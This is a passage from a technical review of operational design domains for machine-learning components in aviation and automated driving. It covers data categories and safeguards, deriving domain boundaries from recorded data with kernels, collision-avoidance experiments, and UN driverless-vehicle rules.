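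These changes affect which part of the system must handle an input. At Mach 0.4 and −1,300 ft, the constituent must work correctly even though its model must not receive the input. At Mach 0.45 and 5,000 ft, neither the constituent as specified nor its model should receive the input, so the surrounding subsystem must handle the cargo aircraft until the engineers correct the ODD.

Raising the limit to Mach 0.5 is the simplest correction, but the ODD would then also include light aircraft taking off at that speed, which may never happen. Adding take-off weight as a parameter would let the engineers set a separate limit for heavy aircraft, though they would need data for each range of weights.

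### From categories to safeguards

Sorting the data this way mainly helps engineers decide what to do about each kind. Kaakai and colleagues arrange the categories in columns and the sets in rows. Each cell contains some combination of possible effects on the system, requirements, learning-assurance tasks for the developers, and architectural safeguards. The table below condenses some of the cells.

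| Data | Possible effect | Examples of safeguards and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal, in-sample | Poor performance on particular known inputs | Detect these inputs and switch to a backup |
| Nominal, out-of-sample | Poor performance in parts of the ODD | Watch for changes in the distribution; check outputs |
| Edge or feasible corner case, out-of-sample | Weaker performance or malfunction | Monitor extreme values; keep the aircraft within its limits |
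| Outlier for the model, inside the constituent's ODD | Malfunction | Filter the input; use an alternative function; review the ODD |
| Novelty, out-of-sample | Incorrect output or malfunction | Search for missing parameters; check outputs |
| Inlier, out-of-sample | Incorrect output or malfunction | Compare the input with an independent source |

In an example of the first row, testing might reveal that the model gives a wrong output for one recorded take-off at Mach 0.2 and 3,000 ft, although nothing about the flight was unusual. If retraining does not help, engineers can program the constituent to recognise those readings and either use another function or replace the input. This works only if the same readings occur again. Speed and altitude vary continuously, so the engineers would probably have to cover a small range around the faulty point, and they would need further tests to set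 its size.

Kaakai and colleagues fill in all four kinds of entry for the outlier row, which includes the take-off from 1,000 ft below sea level. The effect is a malfunction, and the requirement is to keep the input from reaching the model. The safeguards include a filter and an alternative function, and the developers' task is to analyse such outliers to see whether the ODD should change. For example, if enough flights from low-lying airports accumulate, the developers could train the model on them and extend its ODD.

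The same take-off also appears in a second cell, because it is nominal for the constituent. The requirements in the two cells are compatible, since one keeps the input away from the model and the other makes the constituent process it. But only the outlier cell includes the task of reviewing the ODD, and a team that looked up "nominal" could miss it. Writing the layer next to every category would be safer.

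An input filter is little help with novelty data, because the values are inside the ODD. Kaakai and colleagues doubt that a runtime monitor could detect such data, so they rely mainly on developers finding the missing parameters beforehand. Checking the output can catch some errors. If the model should always recommend between 80% and 100% of maximum thrust, a check will stop a recommendation of 60%, but not one of 85% on a day when the aircraft needs 95%.

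"Malfunction" appears in most cells, so the table is of little use for predicting how serious a problem would be. It is more useful for choosing safeguards, which differ considerably between categories. For instance, an independent altitude sensor can expose a conversion error but not the omission of temperature from the ODD. Kaakai and colleagues present their entries as examples, not as a complete list.

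### Applying the categories to images

Speed and altitude are convenient because engineers can plot every data point on a two-dimensional graph, but many learned components work with images. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out the ODD for a system that uses a camera to find the runway during landing.

At the level of the whole system, six numbers describe the aircraft's position and orientation:

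| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

Cappi and colleagues then narrowed the ODD for the component that detects the runway. The runway had to be fully visible and have the standard stripes at its start, and the aircraft could not be in the approach path of a second runway. As with take-offs from below sea level, the available data also determined part of the ODD. They limited it to clear daylight because the program that generated their images could not produce bad weather or realistic nights. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which made this limit unnecessary.

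The next step is to translate the six numbers into properties of an image. Engineers can use the aircraft's position, its orientation and the focal length of the camera to calculate where the corners of the runway will appear. Weather has no such formula, but Cappi and colleagues suggest expressing it through properties such as brightness and contrast, with a justification for each translation.

Sorting an image into a category is harder than sorting a speed and an altitude, because the aircraft's position cannot be read directly from the pixels. Cappi and colleagues knew the distance to the runway for their synthetic images but not for their real ones, which came from YouTube footage. For the real images, they substituted the time remaining until landing, which is too rough a measure of distance to show whether an aircraft was just inside or just outside the 3-mile limit.

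An image's category can also depend on what the engineers intended. Cappi and colleagues list the colour of the vegetation around a runway among the features that should not affect detection. Suppose a detector nevertheless relies on green surroundings and fails when snow covers the ground. If the engineers meant to include snow, the snowy image is nominal and the detector needs more training. If they never considered snow and would have excluded it, the same image is novelty data and the ODD needs another parameter.

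### The case for a separate aviation method

Kaakai and colleagues argue that, because a learned component gets its behaviour from data, a description of its domain should help engineers anticipate the effects of unusual data. Sorting data by category also gives a manageable number of groups. Software testers often divide inputs into equivalence classes, which are groups they expect a program to process in the same way, but a complex function can have very many equivalence classes. Engineers can start with the broader data categories and divide them into equivalence classes where they need more detail.

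The method does not depend on what the component does. Kaakai and colleagues report that engineers were applying it to collision avoidance, safe flight termination and the spacing of aircraft approaching an airport. This suggests that the categories are versatile, but the 2023 paper gives no results from these projects and does not compare the method with any other. Its evidence is the take-off example, which does not involve training or testing a model.

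Kaakai and colleagues consider the micro-ODDs proposed by Koopman and colleagues the closest road equivalent. Micro-ODDs divide the domain by conditions, such as dry or icy roads, whereas the data categories divide it by position relative to a boundary, so engineers could use both. A micro-ODD for take-offs in cold air would have its own nominal data, edge cases and corner cases. Splitting the ODD would also create new boundaries, so a point that was nominal in the full ODD could become an edge case in a micro-ODD.

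Kaakai and colleagues give four reasons for not simply adopting road guidance:

- Regulators approach aviation and road vehicles differently.
- An aviation standard has to be compatible with aviation regulations, and regulators have to accept the argument that it is.
- Aviation requires more stringent assurance.
- The method has to fit the established practices for developing aircraft systems and assessing their safety.

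These are good reasons for a separate aviation standard, but they do not show that road engineers describe operating conditions badly. Cappi and colleagues, whose team included Airbus engineers, followed the draft aviation process and also used the distinction between fixed scenery and moving objects from ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles*, to describe what a camera might see. Aviation engineers can therefore reuse parts of the road taxonomy even if they need their own certification process.

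### Edge cases and corner cases overlap

Kaakai and colleagues state that no data point belongs to two categories for any given ODD, but their written definitions do not ensure this. An edge case has exactly one parameter at its limit, and a corner case has at least one. Mach 0.1 at sea level has one parameter at the model's limit, so it meets this part of both definitions. They classify it as an edge case, which is clearly what they intended.

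Elsewhere, they describe infeasible corner cases as having two or more parameters at their limits. Using "two or more" for all corner cases would solve the problem for a rectangle, but their ODD is a pentagon with a sloping side. Kaakai and colleagues give no equation for that side. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it runs from Mach 0 at 14,500 ft to Mach 0.2 at 15,000 ft:

- The point at Mach 0 and 14,500 ft is a corner of the pentagon, but only its speed is at the limit of its range. Under the "two or more" rule, it would be an edge case.
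- The point at Mach 0.1 and 14,750 ft is halfway along the sloping side. Neither value is at the limit of its range, so it is neither an edge case nor a corner case. It is not nominal either, because it lies on the boundary.

Counting the sides a point touches would work better than counting extreme values. A point on one side of the pentagon would be an edge case, and a point where two sides meet would be a corner case. Kaakai and colleagues note that an oval ODD would have no corner cases.

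Even this rule needs refinement when there are more parameters. If the six ranges in the runway example can combine freely, the boundary has 12 parts where only one parameter is at a limit, 652 parts where two to five are, and 64 corners where all six are. Kaakai and colleagues place feasible corner cases at the corners of the ODD, which would leave the 652 parts without a clear category. The alternative is to call them all corner cases, even though two extreme values may be much less demanding than six.

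Other organisations define the terms in still different ways. Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021) includes the definitions from DIN SAE SPEC 91381, a specification for testing automated vehicles. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) is an entry in a vocabulary for the same field.

| Source | Edge case | Corner case |
|---|---|---|
| Kaakai and colleagues | Exactly one parameter is at its limit | At least one parameter is at its limit |
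| EASA | One parameter has a rare value | Two or more parameters have rare values |
| BSI | One parameter has a rare but plausible value | Several such values occur together |
| DIN SAE SPEC 91381 | The extreme value or mere presence of one or more parameters challenges the system | Values that the system can handle separately form a rare combination that challenges it |

Two teams could report quite different numbers of edge cases for the same data set, depending on whether they define an edge case as "extreme" or "rare". Every take-off starts at Mach 0, which is an edge case under Kaakai and colleagues' definition because it is the lowest permitted speed. It would not be one under EASA's definition because it is not rare. Conversely, if few airports lie at around 10,000 ft, a take-off from that altitude could be an edge case for EASA but would be nominal for Kaakai and colleagues, because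 10,000 ft is well within the range.

Each definition also needs a threshold. A recorded speed is almost never exactly Mach 0.4, so a developer looking for edge cases has to decide whether Mach 0.39 is close enough. A developer using EASA's definition has to decide how rare a value must be. It would be sensible to record both each data point's distance from the boundary and how often similar data occur, because the model may perform poorly on either extreme or rare inputs.

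### Checking the warm-air example

In the novelty example, an aircraft flies at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 ft, but the model responds as it would at Mach 0.225. Kaakai and colleagues attribute this to warmer air, but the drop is much too large for that to be the cause. Warmer air does lower the Mach number, which is the aircraft's true airspeed divided by the speed of sound, because sound travels faster in warm air.

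The speed of sound is proportional to the square root of the absolute temperature T. If the true airspeed stays the same,

M₂ / M₁ = √(T₁ / T₂)

For the Mach number to fall from 0.3 to 0.225, the absolute temperature would have to rise by a factor of (0.3 / 0.225)², or about 1.78. The standard atmosphere at 14,000 ft is about −13 °C (260 K), so the air would have to reach 463 K, or 190 °C. Air 35 °C warmer than standard, which is already extreme, would lower the Mach number only to about 0.28.

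Pilots usually control a take-off by indicated airspeed, which aircraft instruments derive from air pressure. At a given outside pressure, the same indicated airspeed corresponds to the same Mach number whatever the temperature, apart from instrument errors.

The numbers in the cargo example are also rough. At sea level in standard air, Mach 0.4 is about 265 knots, well above the speed at which airliners leave the runway. A cargo aircraft could exceed Mach 0.4 only if "take-off" includes part of the climb. Kaakai and colleagues call their flight envelope notional, so the figures illustrate the categories and should not serve as engineering data.

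Temperature is a good example of a missing parameter. A model might predict how much runway an aircraft will need from Mach number and altitude alone. In air 35 °C warmer, the aircraft has to reach a true airspeed about 6.5% higher to have the same Mach number. With the same acceleration, this takes about 13% more runway, and hot air usually reduces engine thrust, which adds to the distance. The model would give the same answer on a hot day as on a cooler one. The aircraft's readings would look nominal, but the runway length predicted for the hot day would be too short.

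### What the 2023 proposal left open

Kaakai and colleagues acknowledge that their categories still need a formal definition, which would let engineers prove that every data point belongs to exactly one category. They also planned to extend the method to constituents with several models and to subsystems with several constituents, where one component's output can become another's input. An output that is nominal for the first model could then be an outlier for the next.

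The largest gap is the lack of an established process for using the categories. In 2023, no aviation standard explained how to develop and validate a constituent's ODD, or how to verify that data and tests cover it. Kaakai and colleagues promised to present such a process in a later paper. In 2026, Werner and colleagues proposed a framework for describing the ODD because they found that developers had no further guidance on the concept. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues found that engineers still had no standard method for verifying coverage, and proposed one.

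Kaakai and colleagues expected the approach to gain acceptance as standards committees agreed on it and regulators eventually endorsed it. The standard meant to include it, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft, which EUROCAE's WG-114 lists for publication on 31 December 2026. Only tests on trained models can show whether sorting data this way helps engineers find faults, though committee agreement can settle what they mean by "corner case".

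## Deriving the domain from recorded data

Kaakai and colleagues leave engineers to draw the boundary of an ODD before anyone sorts data relative to it. Engineers can do this from experience when there are two familiar parameters, such as speed and altitude, but other domains are much harder to describe. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that this difficulty is often why developers use machine learning, since a model can learn from examples where no one can write a full specification.

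Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), therefore compute the boundary from recorded operating conditions. Their method is intended for complex environments and older systems for which no complete ODD exists. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) proposes the opposite order, in which developers write the ODD as a formal set of scenarios and then select the data that fit it.

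### Polytopes and convex hulls

To compute a boundary, engineers first need a mathematical way to represent one. A common choice is a polytope, a region with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The hexagonal flight envelope and the pentagonal take-off ODD are both two-dimensional polytopes. If a polytope is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, engineers can write it as a set of inequalities:

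A x ≤ b

Here x is the list of parameter values, and each row of A and b describes one side. For a vehicle limited to 110 km/h, one row would be "speed ≤ 110". A row such as "speed + 4 × rainfall ≤ 110" would lower the limit by 4 km/h for every mm/h of rain. Engineers can join several convex polytopes to represent a domain with gaps or dents. But flat sides can only approximate a curved limit, such as the tightest turn a car can make at each speed.

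The simplest way to get a polytope from data is to take the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains every recorded point. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins. Its drawback is that it includes any gaps between the points. If a data set contains take-offs from airports near sea level and above 10,000 ft but none in between, the hull still includes the missing altitudes.

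A convex hull can also be too small. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) gives the example of a circular domain where nearly all operation is exactly on the edge. The hull of the recorded points is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so nearly every new point falls outside it, however many points the developers have recorded. Few real systems operate almost entirely at their limits, but the example shows that recording more data does not always solve the problem.

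### A kernel around each recorded point

Christensen and colleagues build the region from many small pieces. They set some records aside for later and merge any others that are identical within the recording equipment's resolution. Each remaining record becomes an *anchor point*.

They then place a *kernel* around each anchor. This is a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. Its value at a point x is the local affinity, which for a single parameter is

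αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2wᵢ²)

where xᵢ is the anchor and wᵢ is the width of its kernel. With several parameters, the exponent contains one such term for each.

The width depends on how close the other anchors are. With the settings that Christensen and colleagues used in most of their experiments, it is approximately

wᵢ² ≈ D² × ln N × exp(−dᵢ / D)

where N is the number of anchors, dᵢ is the distance from this anchor to its nearest neighbour, and D is the median of those distances. A tiny minimum keeps the width above zero. An isolated anchor gets a narrow kernel because it may be an error. If its nearest neighbour is three times as far away as the median, its kernel is only about 37% as wide as that of an anchor at the median distance.

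Finally, they combine the local affinities into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The affinity score lies between 0 and 1, and a point is inside the ODD if its score reaches a chosen threshold. The score has the same formula as the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs, but it is not a probability. It also does not measure how often a condition occurs, because merging repeated records removes most of that information from the kernels.

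### An example with two anchors

Suppose a developer has recorded take-offs at two altitudes, 4,000 and 6,000 ft, and altitude is the only parameter. Each anchor is 2,000 ft from its nearest neighbour, so D is 2,000 ft. With N = 2, the formula gives w² ≈ 2,000² × 0.693 × 0.368, so each kernel is about 1,010 ft wide.

| Altitude | Affinity from the 4,000 ft anchor | Affinity from the 6,000 ft anchor | Combined affinity |
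|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ft | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 7,000 ft | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 8,000 ft | 0.0004 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

For 5,000 ft, the calculation is 1 − (1 − 0.61) × (1 − 0.61) = 0.85. With a threshold of 0.5, the kernels give an ODD of about 2,800 to 7,200 ft, which is wider than the convex hull's range of 4,000 to 6,000 ft.

Now suppose the engineers know that 7,000 ft must be outside the ODD. Christensen and colleagues call points that lie outside the domain "out-of-distribution" samples. The engineers set a maximum affinity for these points, say 0.2. The program finds the kernel that contributes most at 7,000 ft, which is the one at 6,000 ft, and multiplies its w² by a fixed factor, say one half. The combined affinity at 7,000 ft falls from 0.62 to 0.38, which is still too high, so the program repeats the step and the affinity falls to 0.15.

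As a side effect, the adjustment lowers the affinity at 5,000 ft from 0.85 to 0.67, although no one has learned anything new about that altitude. It guarantees a low affinity only at the points the engineers listed. Christensen and colleagues prove that the process always ends. If several points exceed the maximum, the program corrects the worst one first, so the order of the data makes no difference.

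### Setting the threshold

A threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, so Christensen and colleagues use the records they set aside to choose a better one. The developer decides what share of valid conditions the ODD may wrongly exclude. For a share ε and n held-out records, the threshold is the kth-lowest affinity among those records, where

k = ε(n + 1), rounded down

With 99 held-out records and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest affinity. If a future record comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the ODD has at most a 5% chance of wrongly excluding it. A 1% limit requires at least 99 held-out records.

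In tests on three artificial domains, limits of 1%, 5% and 10% led to wrong exclusions in 0.6–1.1%, 4.9–5.2% and 9.9–10.4% of cases. (The guarantee is an average over many possible data sets, so single results can slightly exceed the limit.)

The guarantee covers wrongly excluding a safe condition, which makes a system less useful. Wrongly including an unsafe condition is more dangerous because it can cause an accident. Christensen and colleagues limit this error separately, by shrinking kernels near known out-of-domain points and by calculating how far the region can extend beyond the true domain. In the same three domains, the region correctly excluded 93.6–99.8% of out-of-domain points.

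### Tests on domains with a known shape

Artificial domains are useful because the correct answer is known. Christensen and colleagues drew 1,000 anchors from each of several shapes and compared the computed region with the true one. They divided the area shared by the two regions by the total area the regions cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The results below are for a threshold of 0.5, in a square with sides 10 units long.

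| True domain | Overlap: kernels | Overlap: convex hull | Mean distance of wrongly included points from the boundary: kernels | Same distance: convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Two separate discs | 0.855 | 0.488 | 0.11 | 1.04 |
| Curved band | 0.775 | 0.338 | 0.11 | 1.31 |

The kernels did far better on the discs and the band, because the hull filled in the empty space. On the ring, the hull scored slightly higher even though it included the entire hole. The hole takes up only one-sixteenth of the disc, so including it barely reduces the overlap. If the conditions in the hole were the dangerous ones, the overall score would be a poor guide to which region to use.

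On a domain with five parameters, the region computed at a threshold of 0.5 accepted 86% of the test points outside the true domain. With more parameters, many distant kernels each add a little to the score, so useful thresholds lie very close to 1. Calibrating the threshold avoids this problem, since the five-parameter domain was one of the three on which the region excluded at least 93.6% of outside points. Christensen and colleagues also tried narrowing the kernels as parameters are added. This helped, but they don't yet have a principled rule for how much to narrow them.

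Standard statistical methods can do the same job. A Gaussian mixture, which describes data as a sum of a few bell curves, ranked the test points slightly more accurately than the kernels on all five shapes in the comparison. Christensen and colleagues designed their method for certification, where an assessor should be able to rebuild exactly the same ODD from the same records. Shuffling the data changed the affinities only by rounding errors. Christensen and colleagues do not claim that their method estimates density better.

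The paper also proves that the computed region approaches the true one as the number of anchors grows, as long as the kernels narrow at the right rate. If the kernels have a fixed width, small contributions from many anchors add up outside the domain. In one test, the region computed with fixed-width kernels eventually extended 3.4 units beyond the true boundary, compared with 0.1 for narrowing kernels. The proof assumes that anchors are drawn uniformly from the whole domain, but recorded data rarely are, because aircraft spend most of their time in a small part of their flight envelope.

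### The collision-avoidance experiment

The main test uses software that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The next generation of this software needs more memory than current aircraft computers have, so researchers have compressed two simplified versions into neural networks. One advises pilots to climb or descend, and the other to turn left or right.

Both systems have a known ODD, which Christensen and colleagues could compare with the computed one. For the vertical system, the other aircraft flies level, up to 3,000 ft above or below the pilot's own, which climbs or descends at up to 3,000 ft per minute. The two are at most 40 seconds from their closest approach. The fourth parameter is the previous advice, which has nine possible values. The known ODD permits every combination of these values.

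Christensen and colleagues used states observed in earlier experiments as anchors and tested each computed region on a million points. *Precision* is the share of accepted points that lie inside the known ODD, and *recall* is the share of points inside the known ODD that the region accepts.

| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Test points inside the known ODD | 78.9% | 73.8% |
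| Precision at the lowest threshold | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Recall at the lowest threshold | 0.633 | 0.655 |
| Recall at a threshold of 0.9999 | 0.558 | 0.406 |

Precision stayed above 0.99 for both systems at every threshold, but high precision was relatively easy to achieve in this test. Accepting every test point would already give a precision of 0.789 for the vertical system. The known ODD is also a simple box containing all the anchors, so even their convex hull would stay inside it.

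A harder test is whether the method can leave out a dangerous region in the middle of the data. For the vertical system, Christensen and colleagues excluded encounters in which the aircraft were within 300 ft of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. They then measured how often each method wrongly accepted new points from this region:

- The convex hull accepted 54.7%.
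- The kernels accepted 4.2%.
- The kernels accepted 0.55% after the program had shrunk those near known out-of-domain points.

This is the best evidence for preferring kernels to a convex hull. However, the last improvement required examples of forbidden conditions, and an engineer could also have excluded the region here with a two-line rule and made no errors. Kernels are more valuable when no one can state such a rule.

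Engineers also need to check how they represent each parameter. In the horizontal system, bearings of 179° and −179° are 2° apart, but the kernels measure the difference as 358°.

### What the low recall means

At the lowest threshold, the computed region for the vertical system left out about 290,000 of the 789,000 test points inside the known ODD. Christensen and colleagues attribute this to parts of the ODD that the recorded states never reached. Their results support this explanation, because recall was still 0.63 when they used only 5,000 randomly chosen anchors. The shortfall therefore does not come from having too few records, and the developers would need records of different situations to reduce it.

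A situation may be missing from the recorded data because it cannot occur or because the earlier experiments did not include it. For example, the data may contain no aircraft descending at 3,000 ft per minute just after the system has told its pilot to climb. If this combination cannot occur, the known ODD is too large and the computed ODD is more accurate. If it is a rare emergency, the computed ODD is too small. The records look the same in both cases, so someone who understands the aircraft has to decide which applies. Wrongly excluding the emergency could be serious, because a system that switched itself off outside the computed ODD would leave the pilot without advice.

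### When two ODDs count as the same

To compare a computed ODD with a written one, Christensen and colleagues define when two ODDs are *similar*. Each ODD has a function that turns operating conditions into data, and two ODDs are similar if they can produce exactly the same set of data.

In their example, the first ODD has two nonnegative parameters, x₁ and x₂, whose sum is at most 2, and its function outputs that sum. The second has a single parameter between 0 and 2, which its function outputs unchanged. Both functions output exactly the numbers from 0 to 2, so the ODDs are similar, even though one is a triangle and the other a line segment.

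The definition reflects a limit of working from data. If a data set contains only the brightness of images, developers cannot tell whether a dark image came from nightfall or a thick cloud. Two ODDs that differ only in this respect would be similar under the definition.

But very different ODDs can also count as similar under this definition. For the vertical system, Christensen and colleagues use the collision-avoidance policy as the function, so the "data" are the nine possible pieces of advice. Any two ODDs that can each lead to all nine are similar, even if one is a tiny part of the other. The definition also doesn't account for how often conditions occur, so an ODD where it snows every week can be similar to one where it snows once a decade. Precision, recall and overlap are more informative for judging a computed boundary.

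### Dense data do not show that operation is safe

The kernels show where a system has operated, but the algorithm does not check how well it performed there. If a fleet of cars often brakes too late on wet roads and the developers use all the recorded driving as anchors, wet roads will still be well inside the computed ODD. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the affinity does not determine whether a condition is intrinsically unsafe.

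Guérin and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make a similar distinction for trained models. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs for which it is correct:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) is the correct answer. Retraining a model can change its scope even if the data stay the same. An ODD computed from the data would not change, so two models trained on the same data would share it even though one might fail where the other succeeds.

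More data would not necessarily remove such failures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why a model may not recognise a traffic sign. The sign may appear in too few training images. Low affinity could reveal this if the ODD included sign type as a parameter. Or the developers may have chosen training settings that gave the best overall score but left the model unable to recognise that sign. In the second case, the model would fail even if affinity were high.

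Engineers can instead calculate which part of an ODD is safe. Nenchev (2025), in *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles*, does this for software that keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. The same software may run on vehicles with different brakes and engines, whose physical limits can make part of the ODD unsafe. For each vehicle, Nenchev uses a mathematical model to find a safe set inside the ODD, such that a vehicle that starts in the set always stays in it. The result is much stronger than one from counting records, but it requires an accurate model of the vehicle.

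### Drawing the boundary from outcomes

Safety can also be taken into account using recorded data alone. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) do this in *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric*. They begin with recordings of a vehicle's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them, and link each recorded state to the one that followed it. If a recording ends in a collision, they remove its states and any others reachable from them through the links.

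They then wrap the remaining points in an *alpha shape*, a relative of the convex hull that can follow dents in the data. Finally, they replay the recordings and count how many steps in a row stay inside the shape. After N such steps, the probability ε that a step leaves the shape satisfies

ε ≤ 1 − β^(1/N)

with confidence 1 − β. For 100,000 steps and 99.9% confidence, ε is at most about 0.007%. A step lasts only from one recorded state to the next, so even a small probability adds up over a journey.

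The resulting region depends heavily on how other drivers behave. Weng and colleagues compared two simulated driving programs. The first followed closely and could brake hard, while the second kept a long distance but braked gently. The second had the larger safe region in ordinary simulated traffic (33% of the possible states, compared with 26%) but the smaller one in emergency-braking tests (6%, compared with 20%). A developer who used only one set of recordings could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which program works in more conditions. Weng and colleagues also warn that their results for real vehicles may not reflect actual safety, because they did not know how others had processed the recordings.

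Using outcomes to set the ODD's boundary also lets developers exclude failures that they would otherwise have to fix as defects. If they excluded every failure, the system would appear flawless however little it could do. Results such as those of Weng and colleagues are better used to check an ODD already justified on other grounds.

### Combining the data with expert judgement

Christensen and colleagues answer the objection about safety by presenting their method as a supplement to expert definitions. Experts can compare a computed ODD with a written one and first investigate the conditions where the two disagree. In the collision-avoidance experiment, this would mean reviewing the 37% of the known vertical ODD that the recorded states did not reach. When matching their method to EASA's objectives, Christensen and colleagues claim only that it can contribute evidence and say it does not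 replace expert review.

This is a convincing case for giving data a more limited role than "deriving the ODD from data" suggests. People still have to choose the parameters, identify forbidden conditions and decide how many wrong exclusions are acceptable. If no one recorded air temperature, for example, the algorithm cannot add it to the ODD. A computed boundary is most useful for finding dependencies between known parameters that experts would struggle to write down.

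The experiments also do not test distribution shift, in which operating conditions change after developers collect their data. The samples of 5,000 anchors came from the same pool as the full set, so they show only that the result is stable when conditions do not change. Suppose an airline builds an ODD from its existing flights and then adds routes to mountain airports. The held-out records no longer represent its operations, so the 5% limit on wrong exclusions no longer applies, and the ODD might exclude most of the new flights. The airline could add those flights as anchors, but Christensen and colleagues leave to future work how to update an ODD in a way regulators could certify.

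## What road and aviation regulators ask developers to show

After defining an ODD, whether from a taxonomy or from recorded data, a developer still has to persuade an authority that the product is safe inside it. Road authorities mainly ask for evidence of how the whole vehicle behaves. Aviation authorities also ask for evidence about each learned component and the data used to build it. An ODD suited to one kind of evidence may not suit the other.

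### The UN rules on automated driving

Most large car markets coordinate their vehicle rules through the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. On 24 June 2026, the forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. It voted on two versions because its members belong to two treaties:

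- Under a 1958 treaty, an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and other member countries recognise the approval. The version for these countries is UN Regulation No. 185.
- Under a 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States, countries agree on a text and then each decides how to bring it into national law. This version is Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26).

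Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, although news reports in June described it as adopted. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that drafted the rules, also expects it to take effect that month, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

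The June vote established GTR 26, but the regulation does not bind any manufacturer until a country acts on it. Under the treaty, a country that cannot incorporate the text must tell the forum why, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. China has based a national regulation on the draft and added more detailed provisions, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027.

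### Several kinds of evidence for one vehicle

UN experts developed a "multi-pillar" method because every kind of test has a weakness. Road tests, for instance, are realistic but seldom include the most dangerous situations. The UN's earlier guidelines, the New Assessment/Test Method, therefore combined simulation, track tests and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in service. The tests were based on a shared catalogue of scenarios.

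GTR 26 keeps this combination, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) shows, and manufacturers must bring the results together in a *safety case*. This is a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim about safety. For the motorway feature with a rain limit of 7.6 mm/h, one claim might be that the vehicle avoids preventable collisions when another car cuts in on a wet road. The manufacturer could support it in several ways:

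- Simulations cover many combinations of speed, gap and rainfall.
- Track tests repeat a few of them to check that the simulator is realistic.
- Road tests show whether real drivers cut in more sharply than the simulated ones.
- An audit examines whether the company would notice if a software update made the vehicle brake later.
- Reports from vehicles in service show whether the claim still holds after approval.

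The forum's overall standard is a competent human driver, but the rules leave much of the detail to the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

This is sensible because vehicles with very different ODDs need different tests, and it makes it harder to pass by tuning a vehicle to known tests. However, much depends on the authority's judgement, and two authorities could accept different evidence for the same claim. The drafting also still has gaps. In September 2026, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them, and assessments with no matching requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

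### How the ODD enters the approval

With no fixed list of tests, the ODD largely determines what a safety case has to cover. The drafters derived the behaviours a vehicle needs from the ODD, then derived scenarios from those behaviours, much as Shinde and colleagues pair behaviours with conditions. One annex also lists how other road users may behave, and it describes animals as specifically as pedestrians and cyclists.

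In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some other experts questioned whether vehicles should then have to respond to insects. A broad term in an ODD can also create obligations that no one intended, as when an ODD that permits "rainfall" includes cloudbursts.

The authority also runs its own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. According to a European Commission paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the choice of scenarios depends on the driving feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. If a manufacturer wrote only "light snow" in its ODD, the authority would have to guess whether a test with 800 m of visibility was fair. Khastgir's snow classes would settle the question, since they define light snow as snow with visibility of more than 1 km.

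The first UN texts do not include a common taxonomy for describing an ODD. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters listed one among the missing items for a second phase of work, with final draft amendments due by January 2029. Manufacturers can use ISO 34503 in the meantime, and a UN guidance document submitted in November 2026 also covers how to define an ODD.

Monitoring in service could show whether the limits of an ODD were right, but serious crashes are too rare to give an early warning. The European Commission therefore presented research on measures of near misses, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. The research used SHRP2, a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. SHRP2 records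 human drivers, so automated vehicles may need different thresholds.

### The European Union's own rules

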